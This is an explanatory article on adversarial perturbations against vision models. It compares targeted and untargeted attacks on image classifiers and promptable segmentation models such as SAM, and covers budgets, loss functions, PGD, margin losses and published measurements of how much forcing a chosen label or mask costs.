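# Can adversarial perturbations force a vision model to any chosen output?

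## What is the difference between removing an output and choosing one?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to make a machine-learning model return a wrong output. In computer vision, the input is an image, and the change is often too faint for a person to see. The attacker changes only the image, not the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the technique for neural networks to 2013, when two research groups independently began computing such changes with gradients, which are also used to train the networks.

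Researchers call an attack untargeted if any wrong output will do, such as a classifier labeling a stop sign as anything other than a stop sign. They call it targeted if only an output fixed in advance will do, such as labeling the stop sign "speed limit 80". The two are easy to tell apart when a model outputs a single label, but harder when it draws the outline of an object, because making the outline vanish can count as either.

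### What the models return

An image classifier returns one label for the whole picture. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of this research, has 1,000 classes.

A semantic segmentation model classifies every pixel in an image, and its output is a map of labels such as road, car or sky.

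Promptable segmentation models take an image and a prompt that indicates what to cut out. The best known is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), released by Meta in 2023, which accepts points or boxes as prompts. Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, describe its output as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. Pixels with values above zero belong to the object and form the mask, and the rest are background. A mask has a shape and a position but no class name.

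*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta's later version, which also accepts short noun phrases. Given "yellow school bus", it returns a separate mask for every yellow school bus in the picture. One component estimates whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image and gives a presence score, while other components propose individual objects and score each of them. The model then multiplies each object's score by the presence score to get its final score.

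### Budgets and knowledge

Without a limit on the perturbation, the question would be trivial, since an attacker could paste in a photograph of something else. Researchers therefore set a budget, ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expresses this as a limit on the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The most common distance for images is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value. Brightness values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value in the image by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range.

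Zheng and colleagues allow perturbations of up to 8/255, while Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allow 16/255, so success rates under the two limits can't be compared directly. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits are a poor match for real threats, where nobody holds the attacker to a few brightness steps, but defend them because they make claims precise enough to refute.

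The attacker's knowledge also matters. A white-box attacker knows the model fully and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it. Wang and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the model's scores, those who see only its final label, and those who see neither. The last group must compute the perturbation on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the real one. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

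A user of a promptable model such as SAM may click anywhere in the image, possibly long after the attacker has finished with it. Zheng and colleagues therefore count the prompt among the things a black-box attacker does not know. Even an attacker who has all of the model's weights may have to guess where the user will click.

### Every chosen error is an error

The formal definitions are short. Write C(x) for the label that a classifier gives image x, y for the correct label, and t for a label that the attacker has picked, with t ≠ y. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), with the budget added:

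- untargeted success: d(x, x′) ≤ ε and C(x′) ≠ y
- targeted success: d(x, x′) ≤ ε and C(x′) = t

If a classifier C gives a perturbed image x′ a target label t that differs from the correct label y, then C(x′) ≠ y, so every targeted success is also an untargeted success with the same image and budget. Conversely, every untargeted success produces some wrong label and is a targeted success for that label. The smallest perturbation that causes any error is therefore the smallest of those needed to reach each wrong label.

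A model that resists every untargeted attack on an image at budget ε also resists every targeted attack on it at that budget, because no wrong label is within reach. Resisting attacks aimed at one label does not guarantee resistance to untargeted attacks, which requires ruling out every wrong label. Suppose the nearest image that the classifier labels "yield" lies at a distance of 3/255 from a photograph of a stop sign, and the nearest one that it labels "speed limit 80" lies at 6/255. At a budget of 4/255, an attack can make the model output "yield" but not "speed limit 80". *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) makes this point about "targeted robustness", the property of never giving an input one specified label, but still finds the property useful when a full check would take too much computation. Targeted robustness can also be the only property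 that matters. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the defender of a malware filter may care whether malicious files pass as benign but not whether benign files are flagged as malicious.

*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) describes untargeted attacks as both easier to mount and harder to defend against than targeted ones. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, including the one a targeted attack would aim for, so the attacker has more ways to succeed and the defender has to prevent all of them.

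Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report results for an average case, where the target is a random wrong label; a best case, where it is the wrong label easiest for the attacker to reach; and a worst case, where it is the hardest. The best case amounts to an untargeted attack, carried out by trying every wrong label and keeping the easiest. On ImageNet they tried 100 random labels per image instead of all 999, so their best and worst cases there are approximations. Later evaluators also use targeted attacks to look for any error. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image, which covers every wrong label in a ten-class dataset, and counts the defence as broken if any of these attacks succeeds.

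Some papers call targeted attacks stronger than untargeted ones and others call them weaker, but they are mostly comparing different things. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks less powerful because the attacker gets less out of them. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) calls targeted attacks weaker because they reduced accuracy less. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, an untargeted attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 84.3% to below 9%, while the targeted version of the same attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. A targeted attack that reaches a wrong class also removes the correct answer, so a drop that small means the attack rarely reached a wrong class in that set-up. Carlini and Wagner, who devised the attack, report success on 100% of images, so the small drop probably reflects that one experiment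 rather than a property of targeted attacks.

### Counting the outputs

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the model outputs any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the one the attacker chose. *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2018) counts n(n − 1) different targeted attacks on a classifier with n classes, one for each pair of a true class and a wrong class. ImageNet therefore has 999,000, and each may have different consequences for the user.

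Attackers do not choose perturbations at random, so we can't conclude that a chosen label is 999 times harder to get than a wrong one. That ratio would follow if perturbations landed on labels at random.

The number of possible outputs is much larger for masks. Each pixel is either in the mask or out of it, so an image of N pixels has 2^N possible masks. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, that is 2^10,000, a number with 3,011 digits. All but one of these masks differ from the original, but a difference can be too small to be useful to an attacker. No user would notice, for example, if one pixel flipped at the edge of a dog. A targeted attacker doesn't need an exact match either. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold for how far a mask must be from the original, or how close to the target, for the attack to count as a success.

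For a single pixel of a binary mask, removing the correct output and choosing a new one are the same task, because there is only one wrong value. The tasks differ when an attack must set many pixels together, turning some on, turning others off, and keeping the rest unchanged.

### Is an empty mask an error or a choice?

A removal attack makes an existing mask disappear. *Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) interprets it as the counterpart of an untargeted attack, because the mask after the attack differs from the mask before. But the attack pushes the model's output value at every pixel down to −10, about the level of ordinary background, so it specifies the whole output in advance as an empty mask.

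Removing a mask can reasonably be called either a targeted or an untargeted attack, depending on which results the attacker would accept. It is targeted if the attacker will accept only an empty mask, which is one of the 2^N possible outputs, and untargeted if a mask on the wrong object would do just as well.

Whether an empty mask is an error also depends on the model. SAM's designers wanted it to return a valid mask for any prompt, even an ambiguous one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) gives the example of a click on a T-shirt, where the model could reasonably return either the shirt or the person wearing it. An empty mask in response to that click is a malfunction. With SAM 3, however, returning no mask is correct if someone asks for a zebra in a picture of a kitchen. Carion and colleagues trained the model on difficult phrases of this sort,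 which name things absent from the image.

That training gives an attacker a convenient way to remove every detection of a concept at once, by lowering the presence score. Suppose a street scene contains twelve buses, each with an individual score of 0.9. If the presence score falls to 0.01, each final score falls to 0.009 and the model detects none of the buses. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found a similar effect without an attacker. Parts of SAM 3 respond to a concept in the image, but a low presence score blocks every detection of it.

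Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, target this mechanism deliberately. They choose a negative number τ and compute a perturbation that shrinks the squared difference between τ and the model's raw presence scores, both for the whole image and for individual objects. This is formally a targeted attack because it has a fixed value to hit, but the target is very undemanding, since the attacker only has to lower a set of scores and doesn't have to specify where anything should appear. To make SAM 3 draw a chosen shape, an attacker would have to keep the presence score high and also get the pixels right. Removing an output is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can dictate a mask, even when the attack's loss function includes a target value.

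### Two measurements under one name

The standard measure for comparing masks is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. Its average over many images is called mIoU.

IoU measures the overlap between two masks, and researchers studying removal compare a different pair from those studying forgery. Zhang and colleagues measure removal by comparing the mask after the attack with the mask on the clean image, so a low number means success. Zheng and colleagues, who try to make SAM produce a mask taken from another picture, compare the mask after the attack with that target mask, so a high number means success. Both papers report the result as "mIoU", but a value of 0.05 would mean the attack succeeded in the first paper and failed in the second.

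For example, an object mask might cover 1,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, while an attacker wants a mask with a different 1,000-pixel shape in an empty corner. If the attack leaves a mask of only 100 of the original pixels, the IoU with the old mask is 100/1,000, or 0.1, which counts as removal. If the attack produces a mask that covers 800 pixels of the desired shape and 200 background pixels, the shared area is 800 pixels and the combined area is 1,200, so the IoU with the target is 0.67. The table lists these and some other outcomes.

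| Mask after the attack | IoU with the old mask | IoU with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0 | 0 |
| 100 of the original pixels remain | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mask spreads over the entire image | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 pixels in some third place | 0 | 0 |
| 800 target pixels and 200 stray ones | 0 | 0.67 |

Low overlap with the old mask is evidence that the attacker broke something, but it doesn't show whether the attacker controlled the new mask. A mask that has shrunk to almost nothing and one that has grown to cover the whole image can both have an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.1 with the old mask. An arbitrary mask and a mask close to the one the attacker wanted can both score 0. Low overlap may not even indicate an error. *Segment Anything* (2023), which introduced SAM, cautions that one input may have several valid masks. If a T-shirt takes up 30% of the pixels of the person wearing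 it, a switch from person to shirt gives an IoU of 0.3, and both masks are correct.

Forcing a model to produce a chosen mask also limits how much the output can overlap with the old mask, much as forcing a chosen label rules out the old label. This holds when the target and the old mask do not overlap. Because 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, the output's IoU with the old mask can be at most 1 minus its IoU with the target. A forgery that scores 0.67 against the target therefore cannot score above 0.33 against the original.

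The guarantee weakens when the target partly overlaps the old mask, and the target measure then needs a baseline too. If the two 1,000-pixel shapes share 600 pixels, their IoU is already 600/1,400, or 0.43, before the attack.

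## How is a perturbation for a chosen output computed?

The earliest gradient-based method for neural networks already aimed at a chosen label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x and a label t of their choice, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier output t:

- minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = t, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

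Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. An optimizer can't make much use of the condition C(x + r) = t, because the label changes abruptly from one class to another and doesn't show which way to adjust r. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the classifier gets closer to outputting t, and minimized c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t). The constant c sets how heavily the perturbation's size is penalized, and they searched for a value of c that produced an image the classifier labeled t. In their illustration for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the model labels all the perturbed photographs "ostrich".

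Most later attacks fix the budget, then raise or lower the loss as much as they can within it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, as in training. For a label k to which the model assigns probability p_k, it is J(x, k) = −log p_k, which is near zero when p_k is close to 1 and large when p_k is close to 0. A targeted attack lowers the loss on the chosen label t, while an untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct label y.

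### One gradient step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method that takes a single step. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for each value in the image, how fast the loss would change if that value rose. An ℓ∞ budget lets every value move by ε regardless of what the others do. If the loss were linear, the best move would be to shift each value by the full ε in the helpful direction, however slight its effect, so only the sign of the gradient matters. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the step for both objectives:

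- untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))
- targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

The formulas for targeted and untargeted steps differ in a sign and a label. Both kinds of step take one forward and one backward pass through the network, so choosing the output does not make a step slower.

Kurakin and colleagues often chose as the target t the class with the lowest predicted probability. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) explains that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another, whereas the least likely class is usually something very different, such as an airplane.

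Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

- untargeted: xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))
- targeted: xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, t)))

The symbol Π means bringing the perturbation back within the budget, which for an ℓ∞ budget is done by clipping each pixel value. If a pixel value starts at 120 and the budget is 8, it must stay between 112 and 128, so a value of 130 is clipped to 128. The attack also clips values to the valid range from 0 to 255.

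Depending on where they start, gradient steps can get stuck at a local maximum where the loss is still low. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget around each of several images. The runs ended at many different maxima, which were far apart but had very similar loss values. An attacker therefore doesn't need much luck with the starting point to reach a high cross-entropy loss, though a high loss on the correct label doesn't guarantee that the model outputs a wrong one.

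### Where cross-entropy fails

Kurakin and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted versions of the iterated attack on an undefended ImageNet classifier, both with a budget of 16/255. The classifier still labeled 25.9% of the images correctly after the untargeted attack, but only 0.7% after the attack aimed at the least likely class. These figures don't measure how often the classifier output the chosen class. Since the targeted attack stayed within the same budget, the untargeted attack missed a possible error on at least a quarter of the images. Both attacks used the same step size and number of steps, so the difference in their losses is the likely cause.

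*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* explains one way in which cross-entropy can stall. Write z_i for the logit of class i. The gradient for the correct label is then

- ∇J(x, y) = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

When the model is almost certain of y, the factor 1 − p_y and all the other p_i are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Taking the sign makes even a tiny gradient usable, but if the computer rounds the gradient to zero, the pixel doesn't change. Multiplying all the logits by 100 can cause this, because it pushes p_y toward 1 without changing any label. PGD was ineffective on one CIFAR-10 model because almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that zero gradients also occur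 in undefended models trained to read marks on voting ballots.

A targeted attack, which replaces y with t in the formula, doesn't have this trouble at the start. On a confidently classified image, p_t is near 0 and p_y is near 1, so the downhill direction is close to ∇z_t − ∇z_y, at nearly full strength. The gradient shrinks only after t becomes the leading class. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), its size is then proportional to 1 − p_t. A white-box attacker has succeeded by then and can stop. The shrinking gradient matters more to an attacker who continues so that the perturbation also works on another model. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) lists several losses that researchers have substituted for cross-entropy in such attacks.

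Cross-entropy has another fault, which would remain even with perfect arithmetic. It measures the probability of the correct class, but the classifier's decision depends only on whether any other class has a higher logit. Suppose the correct class is the first of three, and an attacker can produce either of two sets of logits. If the logits are 1, 0.9 and 0.9, the correct class has a probability of only 0.36, but the classifier still chooses it. If they are 1, 1.1 and −3, the correct class has a probability of 0.47, but the classifier chooses the second class. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy produces the first set, where the correct class has the lower probability, and so fails to change the label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a complete classifier on which this happens.

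*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) shows that aiming for a specific wrong class can help an attack even when any error would count as success. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, tries random changes and keeps those that improve the loss. With cross-entropy on the correct label, it succeeded on 85.0% of images against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. Success rose to 98.0% when the attack instead fixed a wrong class as its target early in the run.

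### The margin loss

Carlini and Wagner work with the logits themselves and compare only the classes that decide the label:

- untargeted, to maximize: (highest logit among the wrong classes) − z_y
- targeted, to minimize: max( (highest logit among all classes except t) − z_t, −κ )

The untargeted version is positive exactly when the label is wrong. When κ is above zero, the targeted version is negative exactly when the label is t. κ sets how far t must lead before the loss stops falling. At κ = 0, the loss stops falling as soon as t ties with the highest-scoring other class, while a larger κ requires a more confident error. In the Square Attack experiment, the untargeted margin loss, which already follows the highest-scoring wrong class, succeeded on 98.7% of images, and fixing a target brought no further gain.

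Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for targeted attacks, using their own version of the search for the smallest perturbation. On handwritten digits with random targets, the margin loss on logits reached the target every time. In one configuration, three losses built directly on probabilities reached it on only 44% to 55% of images, and on 17% to 24% when the target was the hardest one for each image. These losses do worse because the slope of p_t, the target's probability, is proportional to p_t itself. On a clean image p_t is tiny, so the attacker must give the loss a very large weight to start the search, and that weight is far too large once p_t has grown.

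They explain the results for cross-entropy on the target in the same way. Cross-entropy never failed, but it needed larger perturbations than the margin loss. They measured its average slope at about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial one. The tiny slope near the clean image is odd because the logarithm in −log p_t should cancel the tiny factor, so their explanation fits the losses on raw probabilities better than it fits cross-entropy. Logits do have a practical advantage in other tests. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that Carlini and Wagner's attack on two small CIFAR-10 models had 100% success with the logit loss, but 88.62% and 93.41% with a loss computed after the softmax.

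Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that the margin loss and cross-entropy do about equally well on most models. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Using both losses in the same run produced stronger attacks.

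### Targeted attacks as a search for any error

The wrong class that scores closest to the correct one on the clean image can be impossible to reach within the perturbation budget, while a lower-scoring class can be reached by moving in another direction. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has three classes and a single input value. Increasing the input raises the score of one wrong class, but not enough to overtake the correct class within the budget, while decreasing it lets the other wrong class overtake. The random start determines which direction an attack on the margin loss takes, so with two starts the attack succeeds 75% of the time.

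Gowal and colleagues' method, MultiTargeted, runs one attack for each wrong class t, maximizing z_t − z_y, the gap between that class's score and the correct class's score. In a linear model, this gap has no local maxima below its highest value, so each run always finds that value. Gowal and colleagues prove that running once per wrong class finds an optimal attack on any linear model if the budget region is convex (without dents or holes, like the ℓ∞ budget). In a million random three-class linear models, ordinary PGD with two starts found 96.16% of the available errors, while MultiTargeted found all of them. No such proof covers deep networks, and ordinary PGD does better in some constructed examples. On Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 model, which had kept 46% accuracy in their own tests, MultiTargeted at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 44.03%.

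AutoAttack, the ensemble that targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, includes two targeted attacks. One is PGD with an automatic step size, and its loss is the margin between z_t and z_y divided by the spread of the leading logits. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant therefore leaves the loss unchanged, apart from rounding.

These attacks count as successful if any class other than y wins, and their loss is designed only to raise t's score above y's. An attacker who wants the output to be t must also keep every other class's score below t's. A small example shows that the difference can matter.

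### What a chosen label costs in a linear model

Suppose a classifier has three classes, A, B and C. Each class has its own block of 100 pixels, and its logit is the sum of the pixel values in that block plus a constant. For one image the logits are 2, 1 and −1, so the classifier labels it A. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each one by up to e.

Lowering all of A's pixels by e reduces A's logit by 100e, and raising all of B's pixels by e increases B's logit by 100e. The gap between any two logits can therefore shrink by 200e. B starts 1 behind A and overtakes it once e exceeds 1/200, or 0.005. C starts 3 behind A and can overtake it only if e exceeds 3/200, or 0.015. The table shows the result of a gradient-sign step for three losses.

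| Budget e | Raise the loss on A | Lower the loss on C | Raise only z_C − z_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | A 1.6, B 1.4, C −0.6: label A | A 1.6, B 0.6, C −0.6: label A | A 1.6, B 1, C −0.6: label A |
| 0.006 | A 1.4, B 1.6, C −0.4: label B | A 1.4, B 0.4, C −0.4: label A | A 1.4, B 1, C −0.4: label A |
| 0.012 | A 0.8, B 2.2, C 0.2: label B | A 0.8, B −0.2, C 0.2: label A | A 0.8, B 1, C 0.2: label B |
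| 0.016 | A 0.4, B 2.6, C 0.6: label B | A 0.4, B −0.6, C 0.6: label C | A 0.4, B 1, C 0.6: label B |

Between 0.005 and 0.015, the attack aimed at C fails to change the correct label, even though an error is possible, because it lowers B along with A. This is one way a targeted attack can reduce accuracy less than an untargeted one. The attack in the last column uses MultiTargeted's loss and leaves B's pixels unchanged. At 0.016 it puts C ahead of A, but the model outputs B, which is enough for a robustness test but doesn't help someone who needs C.

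Now give each class a block of 10,000 pixels and keep the same three logits. A gap can now shrink by 20,000e, so changing the label at all requires e above 0.00005, and getting C requires e above 0.00015. C still requires three times as large a change as B, but both changes are far smaller than one brightness step, which is 1/255 or about 0.004. An ordinary image file can't store such small changes, but the attacker can instead raise 256 of B's pixels by one step to get B, or 766 of C's pixels to get C. More generally, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each input by ε can shift the output by εmn, so the possible shift grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same.

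The wrong class that needs the smallest perturbation is not always the one with the second-highest logit. In a linear model, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that makes the logits of t and y equal is the gap z_y − z_t divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights. If C had 1,000 pixels in the first version of the example and A and B still had 100, C would overtake A at 3/1,100, or about 0.0027, and would be easier to reach than B despite its lower logit. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, use the Euclidean version of this ratio to choose targets for real networks. They compute it for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and attack the nine with the smallest ratios. In their tests, this succeeded on every image that AutoAttack broke, and on several more, with about a fifth of the computation. On two ImageNet photographs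 that AutoAttack failed to break, the classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

### What the linear model leaves out

Against Kurakin and colleagues' undefended classifier, many small steps toward the least likely class caused more errors than a single step. A single step left 27.2% of images correctly labeled at a budget of 8/255 and 29.5% at 16/255, while many small steps left 1.8% and 0.7%. In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step would work as well as many and a larger budget would never weaken the attack. In this classifier, the first gradient apparently points in a useful direction but stops being a good guide before the attacker has used the whole budget.

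Researchers disagree about how far networks are from linear at this scale. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the linear pieces in a network's output along a line, finds more in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions, and concludes that the linear explanation of adversarial examples rests on a false assumption. Carlini and Wagner tracked the target's logit along the straight line from each of 1,000 images to its adversarial version and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible because a curve can consist of many short pieces with nearly the same slope. A roughly steady slope is enough for choosing a target. Melamed and colleagues prove that the slope stays steady for a class of two-layer networks in directions at right angles to the data, but the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

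The example also gives each class its own pixels. In a real network, every class's score depends on the whole image, and a change that raises the score for "wolf" probably raises the score for "husky" too. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class at once. This is a modest limitation for attacks on a classifier, which has only one label to change, but a much larger one when the output is a map.

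### From one label to a map of labels

The loss extends easily to segmentation. If the attacker wants label t_p at each pixel p, the total loss is the sum of the losses at the separate pixels:

- L(x′) = Σ J_p(x′, t_p), summed over all pixels p

PGD then works as before, and each step still takes one forward and one backward pass. However, the gradient of the sum is the sum of the individual gradients, which can conflict because they all apply to the same image.

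Suppose an attacker wants to push one output pixel of a binary mask from a logit of 0 to −1 and another from 0 to +1, changing each input pixel by at most e. If each output sums its own 100 input pixels, e = 0.01 is enough for both. It would also be enough for 1,000 such outputs, because none of them interferes with another. If the two outputs share 50 of their 100 inputs, any change to a shared input moves both logits the same way, which helps one and harms the other. Only each output's 50 unshared inputs are useful, so the attacker needs e = 0.02. With 90 shared inputs, the attacker needs e = 0.1, and with all 100 shared, no e is large enough. If the attacker wants both logits to go down to −1, however, e = 0.01 is enough no matter how many inputs they share.

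Neighbouring outputs of a segmentation network depend on largely the same part of the image. A removal attack pushes them all in one direction, so a change to one shared input can help move all of them, but drawing an edge requires neighbours to move apart. Real networks weight the shared inputs differently for each output, which makes neighbours easier to separate than if their weights were identical. The more similar two outputs' weights are, the larger the perturbation needed to separate them.

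The sum also affects which pixels influence the search most. In an untargeted attack with cross-entropy, the gradient of each pixel's loss with respect to its correct logit has magnitude proportional to 1 − p_y, so pixels that are already wrong contribute most and confidently correct ones contribute very little. In a targeted attack the factor is 1 − p_t, so a pixel's contribution fades as it reaches its target. The floor of −κ in the margin loss has the same effect but more abruptly, and the ClipMSE loss used against SAM also stops rewarding pixels that are already far enough past the decision boundary.

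The loss summed over all pixels can be low even when the attack has failed. If the chosen mask contains one object covering 1% of an otherwise empty image, an empty output already gets 99% of the pixels right. The attacker may therefore have to give the object's pixels extra weight in the sum for the object to appear in the output at all.

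## Can any image be given any label, and what does the choice cost?

A white-box attacker can make an undefended image classifier output almost any label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gave systematic evidence of this by attacking LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The attack changes a few pixels completely, whereas most attacks change every pixel a little. At each step it computes how each pixel affects the ten class scores, selects two pixels that would together raise the target's score and lower the sum of the others, and turns both fully white. It stops when the network outputs the target digit.

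With no limit on how many pixels it could change, the attack made the model misread one image of each digit as each of the nine other digits, for all 90 combinations. A larger test used 30,000 images, targeted all nine wrong digits for each image, and let the attack change at most 14.5% of the pixels. The model gave the chosen digit in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. People still read the digits correctly when less than 14.29% of the pixels had changed.

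The difficulty depended on both the starting digit and the target. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into anything else, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This may be because the attack could only add white strokes to a black background, which can make a 1 resemble an 8 but can't make an 8 resemble a 1. The ranking seems to depend on the method. In Carlini and Wagner's later tests, which allowed pixels to get darker as well as lighter, the hardest combination was turning a 7 into a 6, although 7 had been one of the easiest digits to start from.

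Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. The harder combinations required changing more pixels before the network stopped favoring the original digit, but after that, reaching the target took about the same effort in every case. If that holds generally, most of the effort in a targeted attack goes into causing any error. They link the difficulty of moving away from some digits to the network's higher confidence in those digits. Confidence can't fully explain the differences, because a 2 was harder to turn into a 1 than into an 8, and the network's initial confidence in a given 2 is the same for both targets.

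### What easy, random and hard targets cost

Carlini and Wagner measured more directly how the choice of label affects the size of the perturbation. For each image, they compared the easiest wrong label with a random one and the hardest one. They measured size in three ways: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the largest change to any single value, where 1 is the full brightness range. For ImageNet, they list the untargeted case as the easiest and the least likely class as the hardest.

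| Dataset and measure | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels changed | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| MNIST, Euclidean length | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST, largest change | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, largest change | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
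| ImageNet, Euclidean length | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, largest change | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Their attacks reached the target every time, but a change of any size counted as a success, so the sizes are more informative than the success rate. On ImageNet, the largest change to any pixel was about 1 brightness step to cause any error, 1.5 steps for a random label and 2.5 for the least likely one. All three are far below the common limit of 8 steps, so choosing the label would make little difference to an attacker working within that limit.

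The choice of label seems to make a much bigger difference when measured by the number of pixels changed. Forcing the least likely ImageNet class required changing 5,200 pixels, 108 times as many as an untargeted error, probably because the attack uses the most influential pixels first and each additional one contributes less. That is still only 5.8% of a 299-by-299 image.

Carlini and Wagner also write that they could give an ImageNet picture any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes a value by one brightness step. Their averages for targeted attacks are above one step, so the claim can hold for some images and labels but not for most.

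A weak attack can make forcing a chosen label look much harder than it is. Carlini and Wagner also tried the single gradient-sign step on ImageNet, searching for the smallest step size that worked. It caused some error on every image, but it reached a random target on only 2% of them and the least likely class on none. Taking many small steps raised those figures to 99% and 98%. Even then, reaching the least likely class required a maximum pixel change of 0.03, which was 7.5 times the change needed to cause any error. With Carlini and Wagner's own attack, the ratio was 2.5.

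The 98% also provides a measurement missing from the older work on least-likely-class attacks. *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, which introduced them, tested all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with budgets from 2 to 128 brightness steps, but counted only how often the classifier lost the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues did the same in their follow-up. Aiming at the least likely class removed more correct labels than the untargeted version did, by a large margin at a budget of 16 and a smaller one at a budget of 2, where 23.3% of images stayed correctly labeled, against 31.4% for the untargeted version. Carlini and Wagner's rerun shows that the attack usually also produces the class it aims for, if the attacker can go up to about 8 brightness steps on average.

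### Why a few pixels can reach every class

These measurements don't explain why, even with a thousand classes, a photograph is so close to all of them rather than only to a few similar ones. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that, with m classes, an attacker should need to change only about m input values to reach a chosen class, however many values the image has.

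Shamir and colleagues begin with a simple case, in which flat boundaries divide the space of all inputs into cells and the label depends only on the cell. Raising one input value moves the input toward or away from each boundary at a fixed rate. If some combination of changes to k input values moves the input toward the correct side of every boundary at once, making those changes large enough will bring any input into the target cell. Twenty boundaries can produce over a million cells, yet they estimate that changing two values is typically enough once the input has more than about 250 values. In their simulation, changing two values reached about 35% of the possible cells when the input had 250 values, and the share rose quickly as they added more values.

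A deep network is more complicated, but many are patchworks of linear functions. This is true of networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take the image x, and any image y that the network already gives the target label. Moving in a straight line from x to y traces a path of scores, from the scores of x to those of y.
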